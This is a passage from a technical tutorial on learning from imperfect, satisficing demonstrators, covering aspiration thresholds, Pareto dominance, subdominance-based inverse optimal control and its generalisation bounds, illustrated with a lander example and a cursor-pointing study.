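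Caplin and colleagues also tried a model in which people examine every option but miscalculate some of the values. Fitting the data required very large errors, and even then the model predicted better choices in the large, complicated sets than people made. It also could not explain why people so rarely switched to a worse option. In this task, poor choices came mainly from unfinished searches rather than from miscalculated values.

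### Is satisficing optimisation with search costs?

Search takes time and effort, so stopping early may be the best thing to do. This objection has a precise form. Suppose that looking at one more option costs $k$, that the values of unseen options follow a known distribution $f$, and that the person can always return to the best option found so far, worth $\bar u$. One more look then raises the expected value of the best option by

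$$\int_{\bar u}^{\infty} (u - \bar u) f(u)\, du.$$

This gain shrinks as $\bar u$ grows. At some value $u^*$ it equals $k$, and the optimal rule is to continue while $\bar u$ is below $u^*$ and stop once it is above. Dean points out that this is a satisficing rule, with the aspiration level now derived from the costs and the distribution.

Simon had anticipated the point in an appendix to his paper, where he derived the house seller's best acceptance price. It equals the price the seller can expect after refusing today's offer and continuing optimally. But the calculation requires almost complete information about future offers, and Simon thought a real seller would start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers came in. A person with several goals also lacks the weights needed to combine them into a single value that can be compared with the cost of searching.

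The two accounts differ in how the stopping level responds to the task. In the optimal rule, $u^*$ falls as search becomes more costly, which fits the lower levels for complicated sums. But $u^*$ does not depend on the number of options, while people's levels rose steeply with it. The values in the experiment followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, so the formula gives $k = 4e^{-u^*/4}$ if people value each dollar equally. The observed levels then imply a cost of about 37 cents per look with ten simple sums and only 8 cents with forty, although the sums were equally hard.

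The payment scheme allowed a second test, because further search became less likely to affect the payment as a round went on. An optimal searcher should therefore have lowered their standard for stopping. Caplin and colleagues found no such decline and suggested that people were using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many situations. Other evidence is less clear-cut. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

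A learner can often improve on the demonstrator in either case. For example, a pilot may stop practising because another attempt would be too tiring, but a machine can try thousands of landings in a simulator without getting tired.

### Aspirations and acceptable trajectories

Shah and colleagues turned satisficing into a model of demonstrations. They define an aspiration by a cost weighting $w$, a threshold $\nu$, and a start and end time, $t$ and $t'$. A trajectory $\xi$ meets the aspiration if

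$$\text{cost}_w(\xi_{t:t'}) < \nu,$$

where $\xi_{t:t'}$ is the part of the trajectory between those times. All the aspirations that apply to one demonstration make up its *acceptability set*, written $\Omega$, and a trajectory is *acceptable* if it meets every one of them.

This model covers the thresholds of Simon and Selten. For example, a limit on offset alone is an aspiration with a weight of 1 on offset and 0 on roughness. Other aspirations can allow trade-offs, such as a limit on the total of offset and roughness. Because an aspiration has a time span, it can apply to only one part of a flight, so a pilot who doesn't mind a rough descent can still insist on a gentle touchdown.

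The acceptability set can differ even between demonstrations by the same person. Shah and colleagues mention growing experience, fatigue and the weather as possible reasons. The near-optimality assumption cannot represent this variation because it uses a single cost function.

Suppose each pilot in the landing example has one aspiration for the whole flight instead of the weights used earlier. The pilot who flew A wants an offset below 3, the pilot who flew B wants a roughness below 3, and the pilot who flew C wants the sum of the two below 14.

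| Landing (offset, roughness) | A: offset below 3 | B: roughness below 3 | C: sum below 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 4) | yes | no | yes |
| B (4, 2) | no | yes | yes |
| C (6, 6) | no | no | yes |
| Average (4, 4) | no | no | yes |
| Learner at (2.5, 2.5) | yes | yes | yes |
| Learner at (1.5, 1.5) | yes | yes | yes |

Each demonstration is acceptable to its own pilot, but the average of the three is acceptable only to C's pilot. The landing at (2.5, 2.5) is further from the pad than A but still acceptable to A's pilot, because A was better than its pilot required. A landing can therefore be worse than the demonstration and still be acceptable, but a learner that doesn't know the thresholds can't tell how much worse.

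With thresholds, two policies with the same average features can also differ in how often they succeed. A policy that copies A, B and C a third of the time each has the same expected cost, under any weights, as one that always lands at (4, 4). But if each pilot judges a random landing from each policy, the first passes five times in nine and the second three times in nine. Shah and colleagues therefore aim to maximize the probability of acceptance instead of minimizing expected cost.

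### How this differs from a noisy optimiser

In the Boltzmann model, a demonstrator with weights of 1 on both features is about 400 times more likely to produce A, which has a cost of 6, than C, which has a cost of 12. Smaller weights make the demonstrator noisier and reduce that ratio, but the lower-cost landing is always more likely. In the satisficing model, it need not be. The pilot who flew C would accept either landing, so the recordings contain whichever one the pilot finds first.

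This can leave a satisficer's demonstrations far from the optimum, however many there are. Suppose that C's pilot tries landings uniformly at random from every combination with a total of at least 3, and keeps the first with a total below 14. The landings kept would have an average total of about 9.7, and only about 14% would have a total below 6, because there are more mediocre landings than excellent ones.

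A poor demonstration also means something different in each model. In the Boltzmann model, C is a lapse that can distort the weights estimated for everyone. In the satisficing model, C shows that one pilot accepted a landing at (6, 6) on one occasion, which doesn't change what A's pilot would accept.

The definition of an acceptability set is less specific than the Boltzmann model. It includes Simon's thresholds but not his account of the search, so it does not assign probabilities to demonstrations. A learner therefore cannot fit it by maximum likelihood without further assumptions about how demonstrators find their options.

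### Learning from satisficers and building them

A learner that models its demonstrators as satisficers doesn't have to be a satisficer itself. The learner Shah and colleagues propose searches for the policy most likely to be acceptable, and it may reach (1.5, 1.5) when 2.5 on each feature would have been enough. Because the thresholds are unknown, improving the policy can still raise its chance of being acceptable after a person would have stopped.

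An agent built to satisfice stops searching once it finds a policy that meets a threshold set by its designer. Simon thought his definitions of rationality might help in designing computers as well as in describing people. A lander that had to keep the total below 14 and stopped at its first success could save a great deal of computation, but it might land at (6, 6) every time. Such an agent has no particular tendency to exceed its demonstrators.

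A threshold does not by itself limit how hard an agent optimises. Artinger and colleagues describe a model by Borch in which a decision maker minimises the probability of bankruptcy. The goal is a threshold, since any positive wealth is enough, but the decision maker still maximises the chance of reaching it. Similarly, a lander that maximises its chance of an acceptable landing might spend unlimited effort on raising that chance from 99.9% to 99.99%. A designer who wants to avoid such extremes also needs to give the agent's search a stopping rule.

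### Why the aspirations are hard to learn

A learner that knew the aspirations could check any landing against them, but a demonstration gives it only one inequality for each aspiration, $\text{cost}_w(\tilde\xi) < \nu$, in which both the weights and the threshold are unknown. C's landing has a cost of 12 at equal weights, which is consistent with a threshold of 12.1, 14 or 1,000. A single accepted landing also can't rule out any choice of weights, because for every choice there is some threshold that the landing would meet.

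Rejected attempts would help a learner locate the threshold. If C's pilot had refused a landing with a total of 15, a learner that knew the weights could place the threshold between 12 and 15. Caplin and colleagues could estimate stopping levels because they saw which options people passed over and knew what each was worth. Demonstration datasets often leave this information out; the robomimic recordings, for instance, contain only successful attempts.

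More recordings would also help if the pilot's threshold never changed, because the worst landing the pilot accepted would get closer to it. But if experience or fatigue changes the threshold from one landing to the next, each landing is evidence about a different threshold.

In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. They proved that many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't identify the right one, because some plainly wrong combinations are about as simple as any, such as a perfect planner paired with a reward for doing exactly what the agent did.

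Landing C has at least three such explanations. The pilot may have been content with any total below 14. The pilot may have wanted a total below 5 but lacked the skill. Or the pilot may enjoy landing roughly and far from the pad, and have planned the landing perfectly. The recording is the same in all three cases, so a learner has to assume something about what the pilot wants.

The usual assumption of non-negative weights rules out the third explanation. If the first is true, a learner doesn't need to know the weights or the threshold, because a landing no worse than C on either feature meets every whole-flight aspiration that C met. If the second is true, the pilot's own landing fell short of the standard, and a landing only slightly better than C may too.

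## Beating a demonstration on every cost feature

One trajectory *Pareto-dominates* another if it is no worse on any cost feature. The landing at (1.5, 1.5) dominates A, B and C. The one at (3, 0) dominates B and C but not A, because it lands further from the pad than A does. Under a few assumptions, a learner that dominates a demonstration is acceptable to the person who gave it, even if the learner doesn't know that person's standards.

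The proof is short. Suppose that the learner's trajectory $\xi$ dominates the demonstration $\tilde\xi$, so that $f_k(\xi) \le f_k(\tilde\xi)$ for every feature $k$. Multiplying each inequality by a weight $w_k$ that is zero or positive preserves it, and adding up the results gives

$$\text{cost}_w(\xi) = \sum_k w_k f_k(\xi) \;\le\; \sum_k w_k f_k(\tilde\xi) = \text{cost}_w(\tilde\xi).$$

This holds for every choice of non-negative weights, so it doesn't matter which weights the demonstrator had in mind. Ziebart and colleagues stopped here, with a learner that costs no more than the demonstration. Shah and colleagues added the aspirations. If the demonstrator accepted the demonstration, it met each of their thresholds, and therefore

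$$\text{cost}_w(\xi) \le \text{cost}_w(\tilde\xi) < \nu$$

for every aspiration $(w, \nu)$ in the acceptability set. The learner meets them all without having estimated any.

A learner with no information about the aspirations can't rely on a weaker condition. If it lands at (2.1, 0), A's pilot may still reject the landing, because the limit on offset may have been 2.05.

### What the proof needs

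The last inequality depends on the demonstrator being content with the demonstration. If landing C reflects a lack of skill, its pilot may not have been content with it.

The learner must also measure everything the demonstrator cares about. If A's pilot cares about fuel consumption but no feature measures it, the landing at (1.5, 1.5) could burn twice as much fuel as A and still count as dominating it. A feature can also measure the right quantity in the wrong way. Suppose a flight lasts three moments and the feature is total speed. Speeds of 0, 0 and 5 have a lower total than speeds of 2, 2 and 2. But a pilot who minds high speeds disproportionately, and so judges by total squared speed, would prefer the second flight, which scores 12 to the first flight's 25. The learner would need squared speed as a separate feature.

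Shah and colleagues give an example in which a badly chosen feature rewards failure. Every state has a cost of 10 except successful completion, which has a cost of 0. A demonstration that passes through four states before succeeding has a total cost of 40, and a slower successful run has a total of 60. A run that fails at its third state has a total of only 30, so it dominates the demonstration by ending sooner. Policies trained from a random start did learn to end episodes early in this way. The remedy was to pad short runs with extra cost up to a fixed length.

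The proof also works for a nonlinear cost that is a weighted sum of increasing functions of the features, such as that of a pilot who ignores roughness up to a certain level and minds it sharply beyond that. It fails for a quantity that can be either too high or too low. Abbeel and Ng's driver, for example, held a reasonable speed, so neither slower nor faster is always better. A designer could use the distance from the preferred speed as the feature, but would have to know that speed.

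The guarantee covers only aspirations about the whole trajectory. A learner can be smoother than A overall and still land harder, which matters if A's pilot had a separate standard for the touchdown. Comparing portions of trajectories can address this.

### Syed and Schapire's game

The idea of using the known direction of each feature to improve on an expert goes back to Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They objected that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee was two-sided: a learner that matches the expert's features does almost as well as the expert and also almost as badly. Their alternative treats learning as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the weights that make this policy look worst beside the expert. In terms of costs, with $\bar f_k$ for the expert's average on feature $k$, the learner solves

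$$v^* = \max_\pi \; \min_{w \ge 0,\; \sum_k w_k = 1} \; \sum_k w_k \left( \bar f_k - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f_k(\xi)] \right).$$

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage over the average is smallest, so the learner maximises its smallest advantage.

This advantage, $v^*$, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first, and once the weights are fixed, some policy is at least as good as the expert. If $v^*$ is positive, the learner beats the expert's average on every feature. With enough data and computation, the learner is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert plus $v^*$, less a small error.

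The algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then moves weight towards the features on which that policy gained least over the expert, and repeats. It returns all the policies it computed, and each run follows one of them at random.

Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated three-lane highway, with features that marked speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One expert drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions, hitting 1.1 cars per second. Their algorithm learned to drive just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. From its demonstrations, the algorithm learned to drive at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both experts' faults.

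The algorithm produced the same results without an expert, driving at medium speed with no collisions and never leaving the road. So with the bad expert, the designers' knowledge of which features were good probably accounted for most of the improvement. Without that knowledge, the advantage disappears. Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure of a feature's direction to include both the feature and its negative. The learner must then match the expert exactly to be no worse on both, so $v^*$ becomes zero and the learner goes back to mimicry. Pareto dominance also depends on knowing each feature's direction.

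The method compares averages, so it doesn't guarantee that any single landing is acceptable. With A, B and C as demonstrations, its best expected landing is (1.5, 1.5). But unless the weights are exactly equal, the lowest-cost landing is at one end of the possible range, (0, 3) or (3, 0). The algorithm can therefore end up flying each of these half the time, which still averages to (1.5, 1.5) even though no single landing is near that point. With the limits of 3 used earlier, A's pilot would reject every landing at (3, 0) and B's pilot would reject every landing at (0, 3). Shah and colleagues note that beating the average reaches the demonstrators' aspirations only in expectation.

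### Subdominance

Ziebart and colleagues kept the worst-case weights but applied them to each demonstration separately. Suppose that the weight on feature $k$ can be anything from 0 to some limit $\alpha_k$. The most that the learner's cost can then exceed the demonstration's is

$$\max_{0 \le w_k \le \alpha_k} \sum_k w_k \left( f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi) \right) = \sum_k \left[ \alpha_k \left( f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi) \right) \right]_+,$$

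where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The worst weights are at their limit wherever the learner is worse and at zero wherever it is better. Take a learner that lands at (4, 4), with both limits at 1. It could cost up to 2 more than A, if only offset matters, and up to 2 more than B, if only roughness matters. Compared with the average landing, which is also (4, 4), it has no shortfall under any weights. Averaging the demonstrations first hides what both pilots would object to.

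*Subdominance* adds a margin to this shortfall. In its absolute form, the subdominance on feature $k$ is

$$\text{subdom}^k_{\alpha_k}(\xi, \tilde\xi) = \left[ \alpha_k \left( f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi) \right) + 1 \right]_+ .$$

The subdominance for cost feature $k$ is zero only when the learner beats the demonstration on that feature by at least $1/\alpha_k$. Below that margin, it rises linearly as the learner's advantage shrinks, with slope $\alpha_k$, called the *hinge slope*. The original definition allows any margin term in place of the 1, but Ziebart and colleagues fix it at 1 for training and let the learner adjust the slopes.

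The margin is meant to cover demonstrations the learner hasn't seen. A landing at (2, 2) barely dominates A, B and C. If A's pilot flies again and lands at (1.8, 4), (2, 2) doesn't dominate the new landing, but (1.5, 1.5) does.

To combine the features, the learner can add up their subdominances or take only the largest. It then averages over the demonstrations. With slopes of 1 and the sum, the landings score as follows, with offset before roughness in each pair:

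| Learner's landing | Against A (2, 4) | Against B (4, 2) | Against C (6, 6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 + 0 | 0 + 0.5 | 0 + 0 | 1/3 |
| (2, 2) | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 2/3 |
| (3, 0) | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 2/3 |
| (4, 4) | 3 + 1 | 1 + 3 | 0 + 0 | 8/3 |

For example, the 0.5 in the first row is 1.5 − 2 + 1. The landing at (1.5, 1.5) beats A's offset by half a unit, but a slope of 1 requires a margin of one unit. Doubling the slopes halves the required margin, so this landing's score falls to zero. No other landing within the lander's physical limits scores zero at the doubled slopes. The score of (4, 4) rises from 8/3 to 4 because steeper slopes also penalise real shortfalls more heavily.

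An entry above 1 means that the learner is worse than the demonstration on that feature. An entry between 0 and 1 means that it is no worse but lacks the full margin. Every demonstration that the learner fails to dominate therefore adds more than 1 to the total, so the average is at least the share of demonstrations it fails to dominate. This makes subdominance a usable substitute for counting those demonstrations. The count changes only in jumps, but the learner can use subdominance to find which way to move even when it is far from dominating any demonstration. The substitute is imperfect because (2, 2) and (3, 0) have the same score, although only (2, 2) dominates all three demonstrations.

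If the learner takes the largest subdominance instead of the sum, the score of (4, 4) against A drops from 4 to 3, and its average drops to 2. The score of (1.5, 1.5) stays at 1/3 because that point never falls short on more than one feature against any one demonstration.

The relative form uses proportions:

$$\text{relsubdom}^k_{\alpha_k}(\xi, \tilde\xi) = \left[ 1 - \alpha_k \, \frac{f_k(\tilde\xi) - f_k(\xi)}{f_k(\tilde\xi)} \right]_+ .$$

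In the relative form, the required margin is a fraction $1/\alpha_k$ of the demonstration's value. A slope of 4 requires the learner's cost to be 25% lower than the demonstration's. The learner's (1.5, 1.5) is exactly 25% below A's offset and B's roughness, so its relative subdominance is zero. A slope of 1 requires a 100% reduction. The relative form breaks down if a demonstration has a value of zero on some feature.

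Minimising subdominance requires less of the learner than closing its distance to the demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues show that this distance, summed over the features with weights $\alpha_k$, equals the demonstration's net excess cost plus twice the subdominance without its margin. With weights of 1, the learner at (3, 0) differs from demonstration A by 1 in offset and 4 in roughness, a distance of 5. A costs 3 more overall, and the learner's subdominance without the margin is 1, so the sum is 3 + 2 × 1. To bring the distance to zero, the learner would have to give up its advantage in roughness, whereas to minimise subdominance it only has to reduce its offset.

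### Which demonstrations count

Landing C adds nothing to any score in the table. The demonstrations that do affect training are the *support demonstrations*, those that the learner does not yet beat by the required margin. In the absolute form, a demonstration is a support demonstration for feature $k$ if

$$f_k(\xi) + \frac{1}{\alpha_k} \ge f_k(\tilde\xi).$$

The term "support demonstration" comes from support vector machines, a classification method in which only the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine where it lies. For a learner at (1.5, 1.5) with slopes of 1, A is a support demonstration for offset and B for roughness.

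The landing at (12, 4), which made offset a third less important in the Boltzmann model, has no effect on this learner, because it is worse than (1.5, 1.5) by more than a unit on both features. Nobody had to identify it as an outlier and remove it. It does affect a learner that lands at (4, 4), which only equals the demonstration's roughness. For that learner, the demonstration is a support demonstration and pulls towards smoother landings. As a learner improves, more of the poor demonstrations stop affecting it.

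A demonstration that is excellent on one feature and dreadful on the others remains a support demonstration for its good feature, however well the learner does on the rest. If the excellent value is a sensor error, the learner will still try to beat it.

The choice between the absolute and relative forms also affects how much each demonstration influences the learned weights. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two forms on a long and a short cursor movement. With the absolute form, the margins were tight for the long movement and too wide for the short one, so the short movement had many more support demonstrations. The few support demonstrations from the long movement still had too much influence on the weights because their costs were larger. The relative form evened out both the margins and the influence.

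### When no landing dominates them all

The set of behaviours that dominate every demonstration shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and can become empty, as Ziebart and colleagues pointed out when they presented their method. Adding features has a similar effect. If a pilot's attempts varied independently on each feature, a given attempt would dominate another with probability 1/4 for two features and 1/64 for the six that Shah and colleagues measured for the lander. Leaving features out makes dominance easier to achieve but weakens the guarantee.

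A landing can still be acceptable without dominating a demonstration, as (2.5, 2.5) was to A's pilot. Suppose again that the lowest reachable total is 5, which puts dominating all three out of reach. The pilots have the aspirations from before: an offset below 3 for A, a roughness below 3 for B and a sum below 14 for C. Three landings within reach compare as follows, with slopes of 1 and the sum:

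| Learner's landing | Average subdominance | Dominates | Acceptable to the pilots of |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 1 | A and C | A and C |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 1 | C | A, B and C |
| (3, 2) | 1 | B and C | B and C |

The landing at (2.5, 2.5) dominates the fewest demonstrations but satisfies the most pilots, because A and B were both better than their pilots required. If the limits were 2.4 instead of 3, this landing would satisfy only C's pilot, while each of the other landings would satisfy two. The demonstrations are the same under either set of limits, so the learner can't determine from them whether to compromise between A and B or to be certain of satisfying one of their pilots.

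All three landings have the same subdominance, and no reachable landing has a lower one, so any preference among them has to come from the slopes. With a slope of 2 on offset and 1 on roughness, (2, 3) still scores 1, while (2.5, 2.5) rises to 7/6 and (3, 2) to 4/3. A learner that adjusts its own slopes therefore also determines whose demonstration to give up on first.

Requiring the learner to do no worse than the expert under any weights can also rule out sensible compromises. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) describes a choice between two routes when the true reward could be either of two candidates. The expert's route scores only 70 under one candidate, while the alternative scores at least 90 under both. Apprenticeship learning keeps to the expert's route because the alternative does worse than the expert under the other candidate. The paper's method would take the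 alternative, since it maximises the worst score instead of the worst comparison with the expert. But to decide which rewards are plausible, it assumes that the expert is within a known distance of optimal, so it still relies on the near-optimality assumption.

A policy that acts partly at random can make different compromises on different flights, so it could reach (2, 3) on some and (3, 2) on others. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) use this approach. They match samples of the learner's behaviour to individual demonstrations, so that one policy can support different kinds of demonstrations.

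## Learning cost weights that outperform the demonstrations

Subdominance gives a score to any landing, but a learner still needs a way to find landings that score well. Ziebart and colleagues search for them indirectly, through cost weights. Their method, *minimum-subdominance inverse optimal control*, adjusts the weights until the cheapest trajectory under them has the lowest subdominance it can get. (Inverse optimal control is another name for inverse reinforcement learning.)

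In maximum entropy learning, the weights are supposed to explain the demonstrations. Here they only have to lead the learner to a trajectory that beats the demonstrations, so they need not resemble any demonstrator's priorities. The full objective is

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \text{subdom}_\alpha\big(\xi^*(w), \tilde\xi_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\alpha\rVert^2,$$

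where $\xi^*(w)$ is the lowest-cost trajectory under the weights $w$, and $\alpha$ stands for all the hinge slopes. The term with $\lambda$ is a small penalty on steep slopes, which favours wide margins whenever the learner has a choice.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps until the weights settle:

1. Find the lowest-cost trajectory under the current weights, by planning or by reinforcement learning.
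2. For each feature, find the support demonstrations, which this trajectory does not yet beat by the margin.
3. Adjust each feature's slope to lower the subdominance.
4. Raise the weights of the features that fall short, multiplying $w_k$ by $e^{\eta\alpha_k}$ for each support demonstration, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The last step is a shortcut that assumes a higher weight on a feature leads to less of that feature in the lowest-cost trajectory, so it works even where small changes in the weights make the trajectory change abruptly. An exact update would require knowing how every feature of that trajectory responds to every weight. Ziebart and colleagues also describe two ways to find this out, by differentiating the planning problem or by changing each weight slightly and planning again.

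Such jumps occur in the landing example because the lander's physical limit is a straight line. As the weights change, the best landing switches between (3, 0) and (0, 3), and no weights make (1.5, 1.5) the only best choice. To see the loop work, suppose instead that offset multiplied by roughness must be at least 2.25. The lowest possible total is still 3, at (1.5, 1.5), but a very small offset now requires a lot of roughness.

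Suppose the weights start at 1 on offset and 4 on roughness. The lowest-cost landing is then (3, 0.75), which is smoother than all three demonstrations but further from the pad than A. With a slope of 1 on offset, only A has a positive subdominance. If the step size makes a slope of 1 double a weight, the offset weight rises to 2 and the lowest-cost landing moves to (2.12, 1.06), still slightly further from the pad than A. A second update, with a slope of about 0.53, raises the offset weight to about 2.9. The learner now lands at (1.76, 1.28) and dominates A, B and C.

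With the straight limit, the same updates would eventually have moved the learner from (3, 0) to (0, 3). For a similar reason, Shah and colleagues call the learned cost function a bottleneck. The learner can only produce behaviour that is optimal under some cost function in the chosen class. Their method trains the policy directly, without a cost function.

### Choosing the slopes

To see how the learner picks its slopes, take the offset feature alone, where the demonstrations have values of 2, 4 and 6, and put the learner at 3. Its average subdominance is

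$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big( (1 + \alpha) + [1 - \alpha]_+ + [1 - 3\alpha]_+ \big).$$

| Slope on offset | Against A (2) | Against B (4) | Against C (6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The minimum is 2/3, and every slope from 1/3 to 1 reaches it. Within that range, a steeper slope raises the penalty against A and lowers the penalty against B by the same amount. Above 1, the penalty against B is already zero, so the total rises with the penalty against A.

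A learner at 5 is worse than the demonstrations' average of 4. Its average subdominance is $1 + \alpha$ for slopes up to 1 and keeps rising after that, so the slope that minimizes it is zero. This solution is degenerate because the score is then 1 wherever the learner lands, which leaves the learner no incentive to improve.

In general, a positive slope lowers the score only if the learner is already better than the demonstrations' average on that feature, because the derivative at a slope of zero equals the learner's value minus that average. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a policy trained some other way, or keeping the slopes above zero.

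Ziebart and colleagues change the slopes gradually. A slope rises when the learner beats a support demonstration and falls when it loses to one. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, worked out the best slope directly. For each feature, the learner sorts the demonstrations from lowest to highest and finds the smallest number $m$ for which

$$f_k(\xi) + \lambda \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m f_k(\tilde\xi_{(j)}),$$

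where $\tilde\xi_{(j)}$ is the demonstration with the $j$-th lowest value. It then puts the edge of the margin exactly at the $m$-th demonstration:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{f_k(\tilde\xi_{(m)}) - f_k(\xi)}.$$

For the learner at 3, the lowest demonstration is 2 and the lowest two average 3. Without a penalty, $m$ is 2 and the slope is 1/(4 − 3) = 1. With a tiny penalty, two demonstrations are no longer enough, so $m$ becomes 3 and the slope is 1/(6 − 3) = 1/3. These slopes are the ends of the flat range, and the penalty favors the one with the wider margin. For the learner at 5, no $m$ satisfies the condition, so the slope is zero.

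With the best slope at each point, a learner at 4 or above scores 1 on offset. The score falls to 2/3 at 3, to 4/9 at 2.5 and to zero below 2. Memarrast and colleagues proved that on a single feature this score never improves when the learner gets worse, so it has no false minimum. They extended the claim to the sum over several features, but it doesn't hold there in general. In the landing example, (1.5, 3) and (3, 1.5) both score 2/3, while the landing halfway between them, (2.25, 2.25), scores 0.76. The sum can therefore have separate low points with higher scores between them. This happens because the slopes change from one landing to the next; with fixed slopes, subdominance is convex.

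### Guarantees for new demonstrations

Beating the recorded demonstrations is useful only if the learner also beats ones it hasn't seen. The *acceptability rate*, $\gamma$, is the probability that the learner's behaviour is guaranteed acceptable for a new demonstration, which here means that the behaviour dominates the demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues call this rate the superhuman percentile and derive two lower bounds on it.

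One bound only requires counting the support demonstrations:

$$\gamma \ge 1 - \frac{\text{number of support demonstrations}}{N}.$$

If 22 of 100 demonstrations are supports, the learner should dominate at least 78% of new demonstrations. A demonstration that is a support for several features counts once. If the learner minimises the sum over features, a similar bound holds for each feature alone. Suppose 12 of the 100 demonstrations are supports for offset and 15 for roughness, with 5 in both groups, so the total is still 22. The learner should then be no worse than a new demonstration on offset at least 88% of the time and on roughness at least 85% of the time.

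The proof is based on leaving out one demonstration at a time, retraining, and checking whether the learner dominates the omitted one. If the omitted demonstration is not a support, retraining produces the same learner, which still dominates it. In the worst case, omitting any support demonstration produces a learner that does not dominate it.

Suppose the earlier lander, whose total must be at least 3, can choose any possible landing directly, with the widest margins. Trained on landings A, B and C, it lands at (1.5, 1.5), with A and B as supports. Without C, it still lands there and dominates C. Without A, it moves to (2.5, 0.5) and does worse than A on offset. Without B, it moves to (0.5, 2.5) and does worse than B on roughness. It therefore dominates the omitted landing in one case out of three, which matches the bound exactly.

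The bound assumes that all demonstrations come independently from the same population, and it holds on average over possible training sets, not for each one. Memarrast and colleagues also require that the feature values the learner can reach form a convex set and that training find the global minimum. They concede that this may be unrealistic for complex models such as neural networks. Having several local minima would be a problem even if training found the global one, because a demonstration that has no influence on the chosen minimum may still raise the loss at another, and removing it could make that other minimum the lower one.

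The count of supports is also uninformative when the learner sets a feature's slope to zero. The required margin is then infinite, so every demonstration is a support and the guaranteed rate is zero.

The other bound uses the subdominance scores themselves. Let $\mu$ be their mean over the $N$ demonstrations and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. If $\mu$ is below 1,

$$\gamma \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N} - \frac{N^2 - 1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{(1 - \mu)^2}.$$

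Any demonstration that the learner fails to dominate has a score of at least 1, so a limit on how often new scores reach 1 also limits how often the learner fails. With 100 demonstrations, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a score of 1 is four standard deviations above the mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, implies that at most 1/16 of scores are that far from the mean. Subtracting this 6.25% and another 1% for the finite sample guarantees that the learner dominates at least about 93% of new demonstrations. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the guarantee would drop to 74%.

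This proof assumes that the training scores are a fair sample of future scores. But the trajectory and the slopes were chosen to make the training scores low, so new demonstrations will tend to have higher scores. The bound is more trustworthy if the mean and standard deviation come from demonstrations held out of training.

### What the method would learn from unlimited data

Subdominance is a substitute for the acceptability rate, so minimising it may not maximise that rate. Statisticians call a training objective *Fisher consistent* if minimising it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model also gives the best result on the measure that matters.

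Maximum margin planning, an earlier inverse method that also requires a margin between the learner and alternatives, fails this test. Suppose a task consists of one choice among three actions, which demonstrators pick 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. To agree with demonstrators as often as possible, a learner should pick the first. But even with more data, maximum margin planning reaches its lowest training objective when it assigns all three actions a cost of zero, which gives the learner no basis for choosing among them.

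Ziebart and colleagues proved that subdominance avoids this failure if the learner may also rescale each feature. The rescaling can stretch or compress parts of the feature's range but must keep the order of values, so that it never changes which trajectory dominates which. Without that restriction, a learner could make any behaviour appear to dominate everything. In the best rescaling, every demonstration that the learner dominates scores 0 and every other one scores 1, so the average score equals the share of demonstrations it fails to dominate.

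For example, the learner with an offset of 3 could not get below 2/3 with a single slope. If it compresses the stretch between 2 and 3 and expands the one between 3 and 4, its score against A approaches 1 and its scores against B and C fall to zero. The average approaches 1/3, and A is the only one of the three that it fails to beat on offset.

The exact result depends on how the learner combines subdominance across features. If it takes the largest subdominance, it maximises the acceptability rate. If it adds the subdominances, it maximises the sum of its success rates on the separate features. These aims differ slightly, because a learner can often succeed on each feature without often succeeding on all of them at once.

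### The cursor study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on people moving a computer cursor to a target. They note that earlier work on demonstrations of uneven quality had relied almost entirely on computer-generated recordings. Their recordings came from 20 people without motor impairments, who each performed 300 pointing tasks. The target was a circle with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, at least 200 pixels from the starting point, and the software recorded the cursor's position 100 times per second. They trained on 200 tasks and tested on the other 100.

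The six cost features were squared distance from the target, squared velocity and squared acceleration, each measured both along the line to the target and at right angles to it, and summed over time. Some people made one smooth movement, while others made a coarse movement and then corrected it. The learner used relative subdominance, summed across the features.

The comparison method was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Both learners used the lowest-cost trajectory under their learned weights, so the difference between them came from the weights alone. Subdominance minimisation dominated 78% of the test demonstrations and maximum entropy dominated 50%. A rate of 78% is hard for a person to reach because, as Memarrast and colleagues observe, at most 22% of demonstrators could dominate 78% of the others if domination has to be strict.

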